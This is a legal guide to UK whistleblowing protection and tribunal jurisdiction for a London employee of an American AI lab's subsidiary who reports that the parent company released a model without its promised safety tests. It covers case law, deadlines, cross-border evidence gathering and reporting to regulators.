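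If an employer is domiciled in the United Kingdom, an employee can sue it in the part of the country where it is domiciled. She can also sue any employer, wherever it is domiciled, in the place in the United Kingdom where she habitually works or last did so. The second rule is the simplest route for a London researcher employed directly by a company in San Francisco. She can use it even if her contract sends disputes to a Californian court, unless she agrees to that court after the dispute has begun.

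People who do not habitually work in any one part of the United Kingdom or any one foreign country can also sue where "the business which engaged the employee" is or was situated, if that is in the United Kingdom. In *Stena Drilling v Smith*, the case of the Liverpool seafarer employed by a Singapore company, Lord Fairley interpreted this phrase by following a European Court ruling based only on how the parties made the contract, including who advertised the job and who held the interview. Smith's first offer letter, in 2011, had asked him to send his acceptance to the group's personnel company in Aberdeen. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had no equivalent findings about his final contract in 2021, which was one reason it sent the case back. A researcher who moves constantly between countries would therefore benefit from keeping the job advertisement and the recruiter's emails.

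Section 15C also treats a foreign employer as domiciled in the United Kingdom if the employee's contract is with that employer, the employer has a "branch, agency or other establishment" there, and the dispute arose from the operation of that establishment.

### Bhatti: a CNN journalist returns to London

Bhatti, who works under the name Saima Mohsin, is a British journalist and former CNN international correspondent. Old Square Chambers' *EAT clarifies principles of territorial and international jurisdiction in CNN v Bhatti* (2025) reports that she was injured on assignment and later lost her job. Her employer was a company in Atlanta, and Georgia law governed her contract. She worked mainly in Asia and lived in Bangkok, but moved back to London in March 2017 while recovering from a foot injury.

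According to Employment Cases Update's *Cable News International INC v Bhatti*, CNN refused Bhatti's request to be based in London. She worked in London for one day in June. CNN in Atlanta then told its London subsidiary not to give her assignments without permission. In August CNN dismissed her at the subsidiary's offices, withdrew her pass and had her escorted out. She brought claims including discrimination and unfair dismissal.

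The employment judge held that London had replaced Bangkok as Saima Bhatti's base from 1 March 2017, so British law covered her from that date but not before. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld this in May 2025 in *Cable News International Inc v Ms Saima Bhatti* (2025), which is officially listed as EAT 63 but cited in a later judgment as EAT 61. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Employment Tribunal had jurisdiction to consider claims from peripatetic employee* that someone can quickly go from having almost no prospect of British protection to having it. A lab employee who has recently transferred to London may be covered for a dismissal there but not for retaliation before the move.

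CNN also disputed international jurisdiction. Mr Justice Kerr held that where a British statute covers a claim, the statute gives the tribunal power to hear it, unless another rule of equal force displaces that power. The Brussels Regulation, which still applied because of the dates, gave a company from outside the European Union no right to be sued at home. In any case, the judge could find that Bhatti had last habitually worked in London and that the dispute arose from the operations of CNN's London subsidiary, which counted as a branch or similar establishment.

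The tribunal had sent the claim documents to the subsidiary instead of to Atlanta, but this did not matter either, because the subsidiary passed them on and CNN responded. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that tribunal claimants, unlike some claimants in ordinary courts, do not need permission to serve a claim abroad.

### TwistDX: suing a parent that did not sign the contract

Bhatti's contract was with the American company, but the example researcher's is with a British subsidiary, so her position is closer to that of Niall Armes and Helen Kent-Armes, the former executives of TwistDX.

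Armes had founded the business. An American company, Alere, bought it in 2010, paying him $5.6 million at once and agreeing to pay up to $19 million more if the business met financial targets. Abbott took over Alere in October 2017, seven months before the couple lost their jobs. The couple sued TwistDX, Abbott, the three individuals in the United States and two people in Britain, saying that all five individuals had acted as the employer's agents.

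A five-day hearing in November 2020 could have settled whether the tribunal had jurisdiction over the Americans. But the defendants asked the judge to strike out the claims, which means dismissing them without a full hearing because they have no reasonable prospect of success. That was hard to prove, and the defendants produced little evidence about how much control Abbott had over its subsidiary. The judge found the evidence one-sided, said the defendants could "only blame themselves" for that, and let the claims continue.

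In 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld his decision on the Americans. Both sides agreed that the tribunal had jurisdiction over Abbott only if Abbott was the couple's "employer" under the Brussels Regulation, or TwistDX was Abbott's branch, agency or other establishment.

The couple argued that, under European law, it matters who directs the work as well as who signed the contract. They relied on *Petter v EMC*, about an employee with shares from a Massachusetts parent, and on *Samengo-Turner v Marsh & McLennan* (2007). In *Samengo-Turner*, employees of a British company had signed bonus agreements that benefited the whole group. When American companies in the group sued them in New York, the Court of Appeal treated those companies as employers in deciding where the case belonged. However, Abbott had not paid Armes and Kent-Armes anything, which might distinguish their case. Judge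 James Tayler thought both sides' positions were arguable.

The defendants also argued that a separate company can never be a branch, and several opinions by the European Court's legal advisers supported them. Tayler did not accept this as an absolute rule. *Bhatti* has since strengthened Tayler's view a little, because the establishment there was a subsidiary. However, section 15C's branch rule applies where the employee has made an employment contract with the foreign company, as Bhatti had. It does not obviously make a parent the employer of someone whose only employment contract is with the subsidiary.

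The example researcher has an agreement under which the parent gives her shares as part of her reward for working. Armes and Kent-Armes seem to have had no such agreement, so her case is more like Petter's. *Petter* was decided under the old rules, but under section 15E of the 1982 Act, courts must have regard to the European Court's earlier principles when interpreting section 15C. She can therefore argue that the parent is her employer for the purpose of jurisdiction.

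If she succeeds, she will have shown only where she can sue the parent. The Court of Appeal stressed in *Samengo-Turner* that treating a company as an employer to decide jurisdiction does not make it one for any other purpose. She would still have to prove that the parent was liable under section 47B, for instance as the subsidiary's agent.

### Whether section 15C is the only route

Section 15C mentions claims against "the employer", and two decisions of the appeal tribunal conflict on whether that wording is an obstacle to suing a manager.

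In *Stena Drilling v Smith*, Lord Fairley held that for employment contracts begun after 31 December 2020, sections 15C and 15D are the only way to establish international jurisdiction. Section 15D was not relevant to that case. If he was right, a tribunal with no power over a defendant under section 15C must dismiss the claim, however strong the worker's connection with Britain. But Smith's barrister had conceded the point, so Lord Fairley heard no argument against it.

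The other side had a full hearing the following year. Sebastian Lapinski worked for a Swedish company in the Triton investment group, then moved to Britain in 2020 and became a member of the group's London partnership. He was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2021. He later brought disability-related and other complaints under the Equality Act against the partnership and six individuals, three of whom lived in Sweden. The tribunal posted the claim to those three at their business address in Stockholm. They replied that the tribunal had no power over them because they were not his employer and had not received the documents in Britain.

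Judge Auerbach (2025), in *Peder Prähl & Ors v Sebastian Lapinski*, rejected both arguments. He held that the tribunal's rules on sending out claims form a complete system and do not require permission to send one abroad. He agreed with Kerr that a statute covering the claim is normally enough to give the tribunal power. The legal scholar Louise Merrett had also written in 2021 that the traditional court rules do not apply to statutory claims in employment tribunals.

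Auerbach then held that section 15C would not have defeated Lapinski's claim even if the claim had to satisfy it. He reasoned that Parliament had meant to leave employees no worse off after Brexit, so the tribunal should interpret "employer" broadly enough to let Lapinski sue all the respondents together.

This part of the reasoning is weaker. A separate rule in the Brussels Regulation let a claimant sue connected defendants in one place, but Parliament did not copy it into section 15C. Auerbach inferred from the government's explanatory memorandum that nobody had intended to restrict claimants in this way. The European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL) blog post *Prähl v Lapinski* (2025) objects that a court needs more justification than that to use a rule missing from the Act. It also suggests that this part of the decision may have been unnecessary, because Lapinski habitually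 worked in England.

Suing an American raises another difficulty, because the old rule on connected defendants applied only to people domiciled in the European Union. It could help Lapinski sue three Swedes, but not a manager in San Francisco. Armes and Kent-Armes accepted that the Regulation gave them no jurisdiction over the American individuals. They relied instead on the tribunal's rule about presenting claims in England or Scotland, but *Bhatti* and *Lapinski* have since held that this rule does not create jurisdiction. The London researcher therefore needs the broader argument that the statute itself is enough to give the tribunal jurisdiction.

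The wording of section 15C supports her. Under subsection (5)(d), the section does not affect any other rule of law that allows someone to sue a person domiciled abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that section 15C is the only route. Lord Fairley considered subsections (4) to (6) irrelevant to the appeal, so he did not deal with this wording. *Lapinski* seems the better guide on this point, but it comes from the same level of tribunal as *Stena*.

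The Court of Appeal may soon resolve the conflict. It was due to hear *Lapinski* in December 2026, according to 11KBW's seminar notice, *LIDW*. Until it rules, anyone suing an American parent or manager should argue both that the ERA itself gives the tribunal jurisdiction and that the defendant falls within section 15C.

### Whether a whistleblower can use Lapinski against a manager abroad

Lapinski's claims were about discrimination, but much of the reasoning should apply to whistleblowing claims too. The ERA, like the Equality Act, makes fellow workers and agents personally liable. Tribunals hear both kinds of claim and use the same procedure for sending them abroad. If it would be odd for Parliament to create personal liability for discrimination and then stop claimants enforcing it, it would be just as odd in whistleblowing cases.

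However, everyone in *Lapinski* agreed that the Equality Act's territorial scope covered the claims against the Swedes. A whistleblower cannot count on that agreement, because of what happened to Maria Bamieh, the Foreign Office prosecutor on secondment to EULEX, the European Union's rule-of-law mission in Kosovo. She said two colleagues there, also Foreign Office employees on secondment, had mistreated her for whistleblowing. She accused her line manager, Jonathan Ratel, of starting a series of investigations into her, and Catherine Fearon, an adviser to the head of the mission, of recommending her suspension.

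The employment tribunal held that the ERA did not cover Bamieh's claims against two colleagues, Ratel and Fearon, but the appeal tribunal disagreed. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office & Ors v Bamieh* (2019), Lord Justice Gross restored the original result in the Court of Appeal. Sharing an employer was necessary for a claim against fellow workers but did not settle whether the Act covered it, so the court also had to look at the relationship between the colleagues. The three had never worked together in Britain. They had gone to Kosovo separately and met only through their jobs in an international mission that Britain did not control.

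Gross was also concerned about the practical results. Ratel's own manager was Czech, and Bamieh had accepted that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over her. Gross thought it would be strange if British law made Ratel liable but not his manager. He described Britain as an outlier in making individual colleagues liable for whistleblowing detriment and said there was much more international agreement about discrimination. An American manager could use that contrast to argue that *Lapinski* should not be extended to whistleblowing.

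The manager could add that he lives in California, works for a Californian company and deals with the researcher only because of how the group organises its teams. If he also manages people in Toronto and Tokyo, British law would expose him to personal claims from the researcher but perhaps not from the rest of his team. Bamieh's claims failed even though the colleagues she sued were British government employees, and the manager has no such connection to Britain.

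The researcher has good grounds for distinguishing her case from Bamieh's. Bamieh's working relationships were entirely in Kosovo, while the researcher's relationship with the manager concerns a job in London for a British company. The manager directs work there and, if he is the subsidiary's agent, acts with its authority. Gross also said that where a colleague is based does not decide the question, and thought the ERA might well have covered a purely British mission abroad.

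He also tested his conclusion against the Rome II Regulation, the European rules on which law applies to wrongs outside a contract, which start from the law of the country where the damage occurs. That was Kosovo in Bamieh's case, but it would be Britain for a researcher whose manager removed her from a project in London. Overall, the researcher has the better argument, at least about acts aimed directly at her London job. Her argument would be much weaker if she had been working in San Francisco at the time, or if she were complaining about how the parent treated the whole team.

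No decision discussed here settles the point, and she should weigh this before naming the manager as a respondent. If he was the subsidiary's agent, the subsidiary is also liable for what he did, so winning against him might add little to her compensation. Suing him makes more sense if the subsidiary may be unable to pay or denies that he had any authority to act for it.

### Deadlines and filing steps

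The shortest deadline is for interim relief, an order that can continue an employee's pay until the final hearing. An employee who says she was dismissed for a protected disclosure must apply within seven days after her employment ends. She must persuade the tribunal that she is likely to win, which in practice means that her chances are more than slightly better than even. Interim relief is available only in the dismissal claim, so she needs to name only the subsidiary, which also keeps the dispute about American defendants out of an urgent hearing.

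For other claims, she must normally first contact Acas, the public conciliation service, and give it the details of each person or company she plans to sue. Acas tries to help the parties settle and then issues a certificate, whose number goes on the claim form. Since December 2025, conciliation can last up to twelve weeks, though she can ask for the certificate sooner if she does not want to negotiate. An unfair dismissal claim made with an application for interim relief does not need a certificate, but her detriment claims still do.

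The time limit for whistleblowing claims has traditionally been three months, counted from the last day of employment for a dismissal and from the act for a detriment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a six-month limit, which the government planned to introduce no earlier than October 2026. Whether a claim gets the longer limit depends on the official start date and the transitional rules. Working to three months is safest, because a claim made by then is in time under either limit. The longer limit does not apply to interim relief.

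Suppose that the manager takes the example researcher off her project on 16 November 2026, two weeks after her report, and that the subsidiary dismisses her with immediate effect on 7 December. Under the three-month limit, her dates are:

| Step | Last day |
|---|---|
| Apply for interim relief and claim unfair dismissal against the subsidiary | 14 December 2026 |
| Contact Acas about the removal from the project | 15 February 2027 |
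| Contact Acas about the dismissal, if she has not already filed that claim | 6 March 2027 |

She should not rely on the later dismissal to extend the time for complaining about the project. The ERA lets a worker count the time limit from the last of a series of similar acts, but after *Wicked Vision* an employee's dismissal is no longer a detriment under section 47B, so it may not count as one of those acts.

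Contacting Acas before the deadline pauses the time limit for bringing a claim. If she does so on 14 December and receives the certificates for all the defendants on 25 January 2027, the 42 days in between do not count. She then has until 29 March to claim about the project and until 17 April to claim about the dismissal. If conciliation begins close to a deadline, she normally has at least one month after receiving the certificate to bring her claim.

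On the claim form, she should give the defendants' names as they appear on the Acas certificate, give the parent's and the manager's business addresses in San Francisco, and explain why each is liable. The defendants have 28 days to respond from the date the tribunal sends them the claim. If they do not respond, the tribunal can decide the claim without them. An American defendant who disputes jurisdiction should say so in the response, as the three Swedes did in *Lapinski*.

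The last day of employment can be uncertain. CNN dismissed Bhatti with immediate effect in August 2017 but paid her until the end of December. Someone in that position should count from the earlier date. An internal appeal, a grievance or a lawsuit in California does not pause the time limit. A tribunal will accept a late claim only if filing on time was not reasonably practicable.

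## When the disclosure is about a model trained in another country

The example researcher's report is entirely about events in America, where the parent company trained the model and released it without the promised tests. British law can still protect her report, because under section 43B(2) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 it does not matter whether the wrongdoing or danger occurred "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", or which country's law applies to it.

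### The wrongdoing can be foreign, but the job needs a British connection

Section 43B(2) is about the subject of a report and does not affect the Act's territorial scope. If the researcher in London and a colleague in Austin send the same email about the same model, only the London researcher can rely on hers in a British tribunal, because the Act does not cover a job in Texas for an American company.

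Lawyers seem to accept this division. In *Bamieh*, the case about Foreign Office staff in Kosovo, Gross quoted the subsection and noted that nobody had suggested it helped decide whether the Act covered Bamieh's claims against her colleagues.

In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Mr A C Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), the banker argued as a fallback that the Act should cover staff abroad who report on activities that Britain regulates. Mr Justice Langstaff rejected this because the Act does not distinguish between regulated fields and others. But he accepted that a tribunal applying the ordinary test of connection may have room to treat a disclosure of considerable interest to the British public differently from one that matters only locally. That might help a researcher posted abroad whose other links with Britain are almost strong enough.

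### What the researcher has to show

Section 43B covers six subjects: crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The tribunal does not have to decide whether any of them really occurred. It asks five questions, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* set out in 2020, in an earlier round of the litigation against Abbott:

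- Did the worker disclose information?
- Did she believe that the disclosure was in the public interest?
- Was that belief reasonable?
- Did she believe that the information tended to show one of the six subjects?
- Was that belief reasonable?

The worker has to prove all five. The information must include enough specific facts to be capable of showing the problem. "Our release process is a disgrace" would not be enough, but "the framework promises a test for help with biological weapons, and nobody ran it on this model" would be. Context can supply some of the detail, as in the Court of Appeal's example of a hospital worker who points to used sharps lying around a ward and tells the manager that this breaks safety requirements.

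A belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the worker reported what he took to be the crime of inciting religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but the Court of Appeal held that the disclosure could still qualify. The ruling is useful to someone in London who has to form a view about American law.

The tribunal may expect more of an expert. In *Korashi*, a case about a hospital doctor, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that an insider's view deserves respect, but that a surgeon should look at the records before alleging that an operation went wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator who can open the test results should do so before reporting that they are missing. In 2020 the Employment Appeal Tribunal noted that this approach may conflict with a Court of Appeal ruling made after *Korashi*, which gives less weight to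 the worker's own reasons, but it did not decide the point.

### When the parent company breaks a foreign law

The closest British authority on foreign legal duties is a case about oil exploration in Niger. Alexander Osipov, whose claim against two directors came up in the last section, was chief executive of an Australian company looking for oil there. The company was preparing a data room, a collection of documents for possible buyers. He told an adviser that, under the Niger Petroleum Code, the data room could include only data the company had rights to. The employment tribunal found that he reasonably believed the company was holding a Chinese national oil company's data unlawfully.

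In *International Petroleum Limited v Osipov* (2017), Mrs Justice Simler, sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, upheld the finding that this was a protected disclosure. The company challenged the finding on several grounds, but not on the ground that the code was foreign law. Simler also thought Osipov had a basis for believing the disclosure was in the public interest, since the Chinese company would want to know about it. Her reasoning did not require anyone in Britain to benefit. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Wicked Vision* concerns who is liable for a dismissal, so it should not affect this part of *Osipov*.

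Osipov's emails about a contractual duty were also protected. He had insisted on competitive bids for an aerial survey, as the company's agreements with Niger's government required. A "legal obligation" can therefore come from a foreign contract as well as a foreign statute.

Niall Armes's situation was closer to that of an AI lab employee. He worked for a British subsidiary and said that a flu test marketed by its American owner could give false readings, in breach of American regulations. One of his emails described a risk that was "potentially a regulatory one" but named no regulation. The defendants argued that a worker must identify the legal duty in the report itself. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, because protection under the Act depends on what the worker reasonably believed, and many workers who need that protection know little law.

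Even so, the appeal tribunal found only one of his seven alleged disclosures reasonably arguable, according to Employment Cases Update's *Twist DX Ltd and others v Armes and another*. In one that failed, he had thanked a colleague for a conference and urged her to focus on the "black swan", which he later said meant the product's contamination problem. A researcher who hints to her manager about "what happened in Texas" could have the same difficulty.

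The email need not name the legal duty, but the tribunal must eventually be able to identify one. In *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova*, as reported by Employment Cases Update, a broker complained that her boss traded through her computer account without telling clients who he was. The employment tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed he was breaking industry guidance or rules, and found that she had made a protected disclosure. The appeal tribunal set aside that finding because conduct can be immoral or contrary to guidance without being unlawful, and sent the question back to an employment tribunal. The description of the duty did not have to be detailed or precise, but a belief that the conduct was wrong was not enough.

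The example researcher can point to SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluator METR, explains that the law requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework and allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If her lab is such a developer, its promise to run the tests is a legal obligation in the ordinary sense.

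She relies on SB 53 for the duty that the parent broke and on the ERA for her protection. The lab might reply that SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only staff based in California, as Kodama and Chen note, but she is not asking the tribunal to apply those protections. Section 43B(2) expressly allows the law governing the failure to be foreign, and it does not require that law to protect the person who reports the failure. The duty falls on the parent and her employer is the subsidiary, but section 43B covers a failure by "a person", not just by the employer.

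The argument is good, although none of these decisions involved an AI law. The lab would do better to dispute what it promised. If the framework commits it to a test only "where appropriate", skipping the test may not break the promise. She should therefore quote the relevant sentence in her report, name the missing test and explain how she knows it was skipped. If she knows that SB 53 makes the framework binding, she should say so. This makes it harder for the lab to claim later that she was only complaining about poor practice.

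### When the model endangers people

The researcher may be protected even without reporting a breach of a legal obligation, because the Act also covers reports of past, present or likely danger to the health or safety of anyone anywhere in the world. An AI model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon could endanger people in every country, even if its developer has complied with every law.

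The main difficulty is the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, an early case about a possible breach of employment law, the appeal tribunal read it as "probable" or "more probable than not". Kraus had believed only that a breach might happen, depending on later events, and that was not enough. Littleton Chambers' *An Epidemic of Whistleblowing?* (2020), a set of slides by barristers, quotes the passage and then raises the question of whether the case is correct.

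AI safety researchers often worry about disasters they think improbable. Suppose the example researcher puts the chance of the model contributing to a deadly attack at two per cent. If the tribunal asks whether she thought an attack was likely, she fails. But the Act refers to people being endangered, not hurt. A driver who speeds past a school endangers the children even though the car will probably not hit any of them. She can therefore argue that she only had to believe the release would probably expose people to a serious risk. If the model is already public, she can also argue that it is endangering people now, which requires no prediction.

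The wording supports both arguments, but the lab can still cite *Kraus* in reply, and *Osipov* weakens that reply only slightly. In *Osipov*, the company objected that it had not yet signed a survey contract, so any failure to seek bids was still in the future. Simler thought this made no difference when everyone could see what Osipov was worried about, but she also treated the objection as new because the company had not raised it before the employment tribunal.

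A report that the parent company skipped a biological weapons test shows only that the company may not know how dangerous the model is. To show danger, the researcher should add any facts that make the omission alarming, for instance that an earlier version gave useful answers in the same test or that users have already bypassed the safeguards. Her expertise will help, provided she has looked at the results available to her.

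### When no law enforces the promise

Suppose the lab is too small for SB 53 to make its framework binding, and it promised the tests voluntarily. After *Eiger*, a report that the lab broke its promise is not enough by itself, even if the researcher feels strongly that the public relied on that promise. If skipping the tests put people at risk, she should base her report on that danger. Otherwise, she has to find a legal duty behind the promise.

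If the parent repeated its promise in an agreement with a customer, skipping the tests could be a breach of contract. The parent may also have broken laws against misleading customers if it kept telling them that it had run the tests.

The lab's internal rules may also help. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* describes an appeal in which a worker named Ogunlami had reported conduct that broke company policy. The appeal tribunal held that a breach of policy will typically also breach someone's employment contract, and that this contractual duty can be the necessary legal obligation. If the lab's policy requires staff to complete certain tests before a release, a manager who ignores it may be in breach of contract. This argument is weaker if the company's leaders authorised the manager to skip the tests, because the manager was then following instructions.

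The legal obligation does not have to come from a contract or statute. Addleshaw Goddard's *Ibrahim v HCA International Ltd* reports that the duty not to defame someone counts. The duty to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others should count too, although a researcher who believes the lab is breaching it can usually report the danger itself.

The Act also protects a report that someone is deliberately hiding information about one of the other five listed matters. If the broken promise involved no crime, legal breach, danger or other listed matter, a report that it was hidden is not protected on this ground either.

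### What she can leave unproved

The researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the parent broke SB 53 or that the model was dangerous. She does not have to prove either, which would be difficult because the logs, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and most of the witnesses may be in America. She also does not have to show that the lab recognised her report as a protected disclosure. In *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017), the employer argued that it had genuinely thought the disclosures were unprotected, and the Court of Appeal held that its opinion was irrelevant.

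Some of the best evidence may therefore be in London: the report, the documents she read before writing it, and colleagues who heard her raise the issue. She needs American evidence mainly to show why the manager in San Francisco dismissed her. His messages in the days after her report could matter more than the training logs. The logs become important if the lab says that it ran the tests and that she had no good reason to think otherwise.

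A researcher should not break into systems to collect evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), Evans hacked into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The appeal tribunal agreed that he had disclosed a likely breach of a legal obligation when he told the headmaster, but he lost because the school had disciplined him for the hacking and not for the disclosure. A researcher who copies model weights from an American server would give the lab a similar defence.

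### Getting documents and witnesses from America

A tribunal can order a party to hand over relevant documents even if the party is abroad. Employment Cases Update's *Sarnoff v YZ* (2021) concerns an American respondent who lived and worked in California. He pointed to a rule that allowed tribunals to order disclosure by "any person in Great Britain" and argued that they had no power over anyone else. The Court of Appeal held that this rule applied only to people who were not parties to the case. The power over parties came from the tribunal's general power to manage cases, as *Employment Tribunals can order disclosure by a third party* (Bowen, 2021) explains. Field Court Chambers' *Employment tribunal/court practice and procedure* notes that otherwise a party could avoid disclosure by going abroad. The court was interpreting procedural rules from 2013. New rules replaced them in January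 2025, so a claimant should cite the current versions.

The parent's documents are harder to get if it is not a party. Sayers's *Who's Holding the Baby* describes a 2011 appeal in which an employee, Forbes, wanted documents that American lawyers had prepared for American clients. The papers appeared to be in the United States, and the appeal tribunal held that the employment tribunal could not order their disclosure. The researcher in the example can still ask for everything that the London subsidiary holds or has a right to obtain. That may include files on shared systems that its staff use every day, but perhaps not private messages between managers in San Francisco.

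If she has a genuine detriment claim against the parent or the manager, one reason to make them respondents is that the tribunal can then order them to produce relevant documents. After *Wicked Vision* she cannot sue them for the dismissal, but the claim could be about her removal from the project. She should not add them only to get documents, because they will cease to be parties if the tribunal strikes out a hopeless claim against them.

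A US federal district court can also order a person who lives or "is found" in its district to provide documents or give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal, under section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code. The tribunal or an "interested person", which includes someone bringing a claim, can request the order. To get evidence from a parent company and manager in San Francisco, the researcher would apply to the federal court for the Northern District of California. An employment tribunal should qualify as a foreign tribunal because it is a public body that decides legal claims. In *ZF Automotive v Luxshare* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that section 1782 does not cover private arbitration abroad.

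Even when an application meets these conditions, the court can refuse it. In *Intel v Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court gave judges several matters to consider:

- whether the person with the evidence is already a party to the foreign case, which makes American help less necessary;
- what kind of case it is and whether the foreign tribunal would welcome the help;
- whether the applicant is trying to get round the foreign tribunal's rules on evidence;
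- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

Section 1782 is therefore most useful against a parent that is not a respondent. She should first ask the subsidiary for the documents and tell the tribunal what she still lacks. Her request should also be narrow, because a request for "the manager's messages about me between my report and my dismissal" is much easier to defend than one for "all records of the model's training". She would need an American lawyer, and the parent could oppose the application or appeal, so she should start well before the final hearing.

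British tribunals cannot force a witness in San Francisco to attend. A former colleague there can volunteer evidence, and section 1782 expressly leaves people free to do so, but the tribunal would have to agree to hear it by video link. If the manager refuses to appear, that may hurt the subsidiary more than the researcher, because the employer generally has to prove why it treated a whistleblower as it did. This is difficult if nobody who made the decision will answer questions.

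### Trade secrets and export controls

If the lab objects that its logs contain trade secrets, that is usually a reason to limit who can read them, not to withhold them. A tribunal can restrict access to evidence and hear part of a case in private, and an American court can impose similar conditions under section 1782. Section 43J of the ERA makes a confidentiality clause void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This does not entitle a worker to reveal every technical detail she knows, and an American court may treat the same contract differently.

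Export controls are a separate obstacle. American rules can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad, or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States. Whether they cover a particular set of weights or logs depends on its contents and on the rules in force at the time. A tribunal order does not remove the need for a licence. The tribunal is unlikely to need the weights to decide why the researcher lost her job, so she can avoid much of this problem by asking for records of which tests the parent ran and when, with the sensitive technical details removed.

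These controls could also disqualify the report itself, because under section 43B(3) a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. It is unclear whether an American offence counts. Section 43B(2) makes foreign law relevant "for the purposes of subsection (1)" only, which suggests that subsection (3) means British offences, but the lab could argue that subsection (3) refers to "an offence" without any such limit. The researcher can avoid that risk by reporting which promised test is missing and why it matters, without attaching the model's weights or the dangerous answers it gave.

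## Reporting to a regulator in another country

The authorities with the most power over an American AI lab are in California and Brussels. California's Attorney General can take action against a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. The Attorney General has no power over jobs in London, so a researcher there relies on a British tribunal for protection against dismissal. The tribunal can award her compensation, but it cannot make the parent company run its tests. She may therefore have to report to a foreign authority to get the problem fixed, and the ERA protects that kind of report only on stricter conditions.

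Under section 43B(2), a failure in Texas can count, so the difficulty is who receives the report. Sections 43C to 43H list the permitted recipients, and the conditions are generally harder to meet the further the recipient is from the employer.

### Telling the subsidiary or the parent

Section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a report to the worker's employer without extra conditions. The example researcher's employer is the London subsidiary. She can also report to someone else if she reasonably believes that the failure relates "solely or mainly" to that person's conduct, or to something for which that person is legally responsible. The parent fits this description because it made the promise, trained the model and released it. The section does not require the responsible person to be in Britain.

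The words "solely or mainly" could cause trouble if the London office ran some of the tests, because the failure might then be largely the subsidiary's own. Sending the report to both companies avoids this problem. It also makes a later report to a foreign regulator easier to defend, since section 43G gives weight to an earlier report to the employer but does not mention one to another responsible person. An email to the manager in San Francisco may not count as a report to the subsidiary, because he might have received it only as an employee of the parent, so she should copy in a director or the personnel department in London.

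The group's own reporting procedure may solve this. Under section 43C(2), if the employer authorises a procedure for reporting to someone else, a report made that way counts as a report to the employer. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel. If the London subsidiary tells its own staff to use the parent's channel, a report they send through it to California legally counts as a report to the subsidiary.

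A lab could also authorise staff to take concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR. But a researcher whose job includes sending METR technical information may not have permission to report wrongdoing to it, and should get that permission in writing.

### Telling a British regulator

Section 43F protects reports to a "prescribed person", a person or body the government has listed for this purpose. The worker must reasonably believe that the failure falls within the matters listed for that recipient, and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true. She does not have to tell her employer first.

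The April 2026 list of prescribed persons, in the schedule to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014, included no foreign authority or specialist AI regulator. The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 changed the list from 2 June. Its additions include the Security Industry Authority and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, both domestic bodies. The government revises the list often, so a worker should check the current version before sending anything.

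The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was not on the April list. Without a listing, a report to it has to meet the same conditions as one to a foreign regulator. It also has limited power over labs. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the AI Security Institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

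Some listed recipients cover matters close to the researcher's concern about a missing safety test. The Business Secretary's entry covers consumer safety and "fraud, and other misconduct, in relation to companies". The Health and Safety Executive's covers dangers to the public from work activities in the industries it regulates. Members of the House of Commons can receive a report on any matter in the list. The researcher can argue that the missing test is a matter of consumer safety if the lab sells the model to British consumers, but her argument is much weaker if the lab offers it only in America.

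None of these recipients can enforce SB 53, but an MP can question ministers. A report that meets section 43F can also help the whistleblower satisfy section 43G if she later reports the matter abroad.

### Telling California's authorities

Section 43G does not restrict who may receive the report, so it can cover a foreign regulator. The researcher must reasonably believe that the information and any allegation are substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that making the report was reasonable in all the circumstances. She also needs to meet one of these conditions:

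- she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or, under section 43F, to a prescribed person;
- she reasonably believes that her employer will subject her to a detriment if she reports to it or to a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the failure, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to be concealed or destroyed if she tells her employer.

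An earlier report is the easiest to prove, because she can produce the email. To rely on the fear of a detriment, she needs reasons for believing that retaliation will happen, not just that it might. A colleague's dismissal after a similar report would help. The condition about evidence is awkward for her because she would have to argue that nobody on the British list covers the failure. That argument would be hard to reconcile with an earlier letter to the Business Secretary claiming that the failure was a matter of consumer safety.

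Suppose she reports the missing test to the subsidiary and the parent. A London director replies that only the parent in San Francisco can decide what to do, and the model stays on sale. Three weeks later she writes to California's Attorney General, one of the recipients SB 53 names for whistleblower reports. To decide whether this was reasonable, a tribunal must consider the factors in section 43G(3), which include who received the report, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer has done about the earlier report. She has a good case, because she chose an authority with a direct interest in the failure and her employer had told her it could do nothing.

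The lab would have a stronger argument if the parent had promised to finish the test by Friday and she wrote to California on Wednesday. It could also point out that the subsidiary owes the parent a duty of confidentiality, since a breach of the employer's duty to someone else is another listed factor. That factor should count for little when the parent is the company accused of wrongdoing, but it would count for more if she had also attached a customer's private data.

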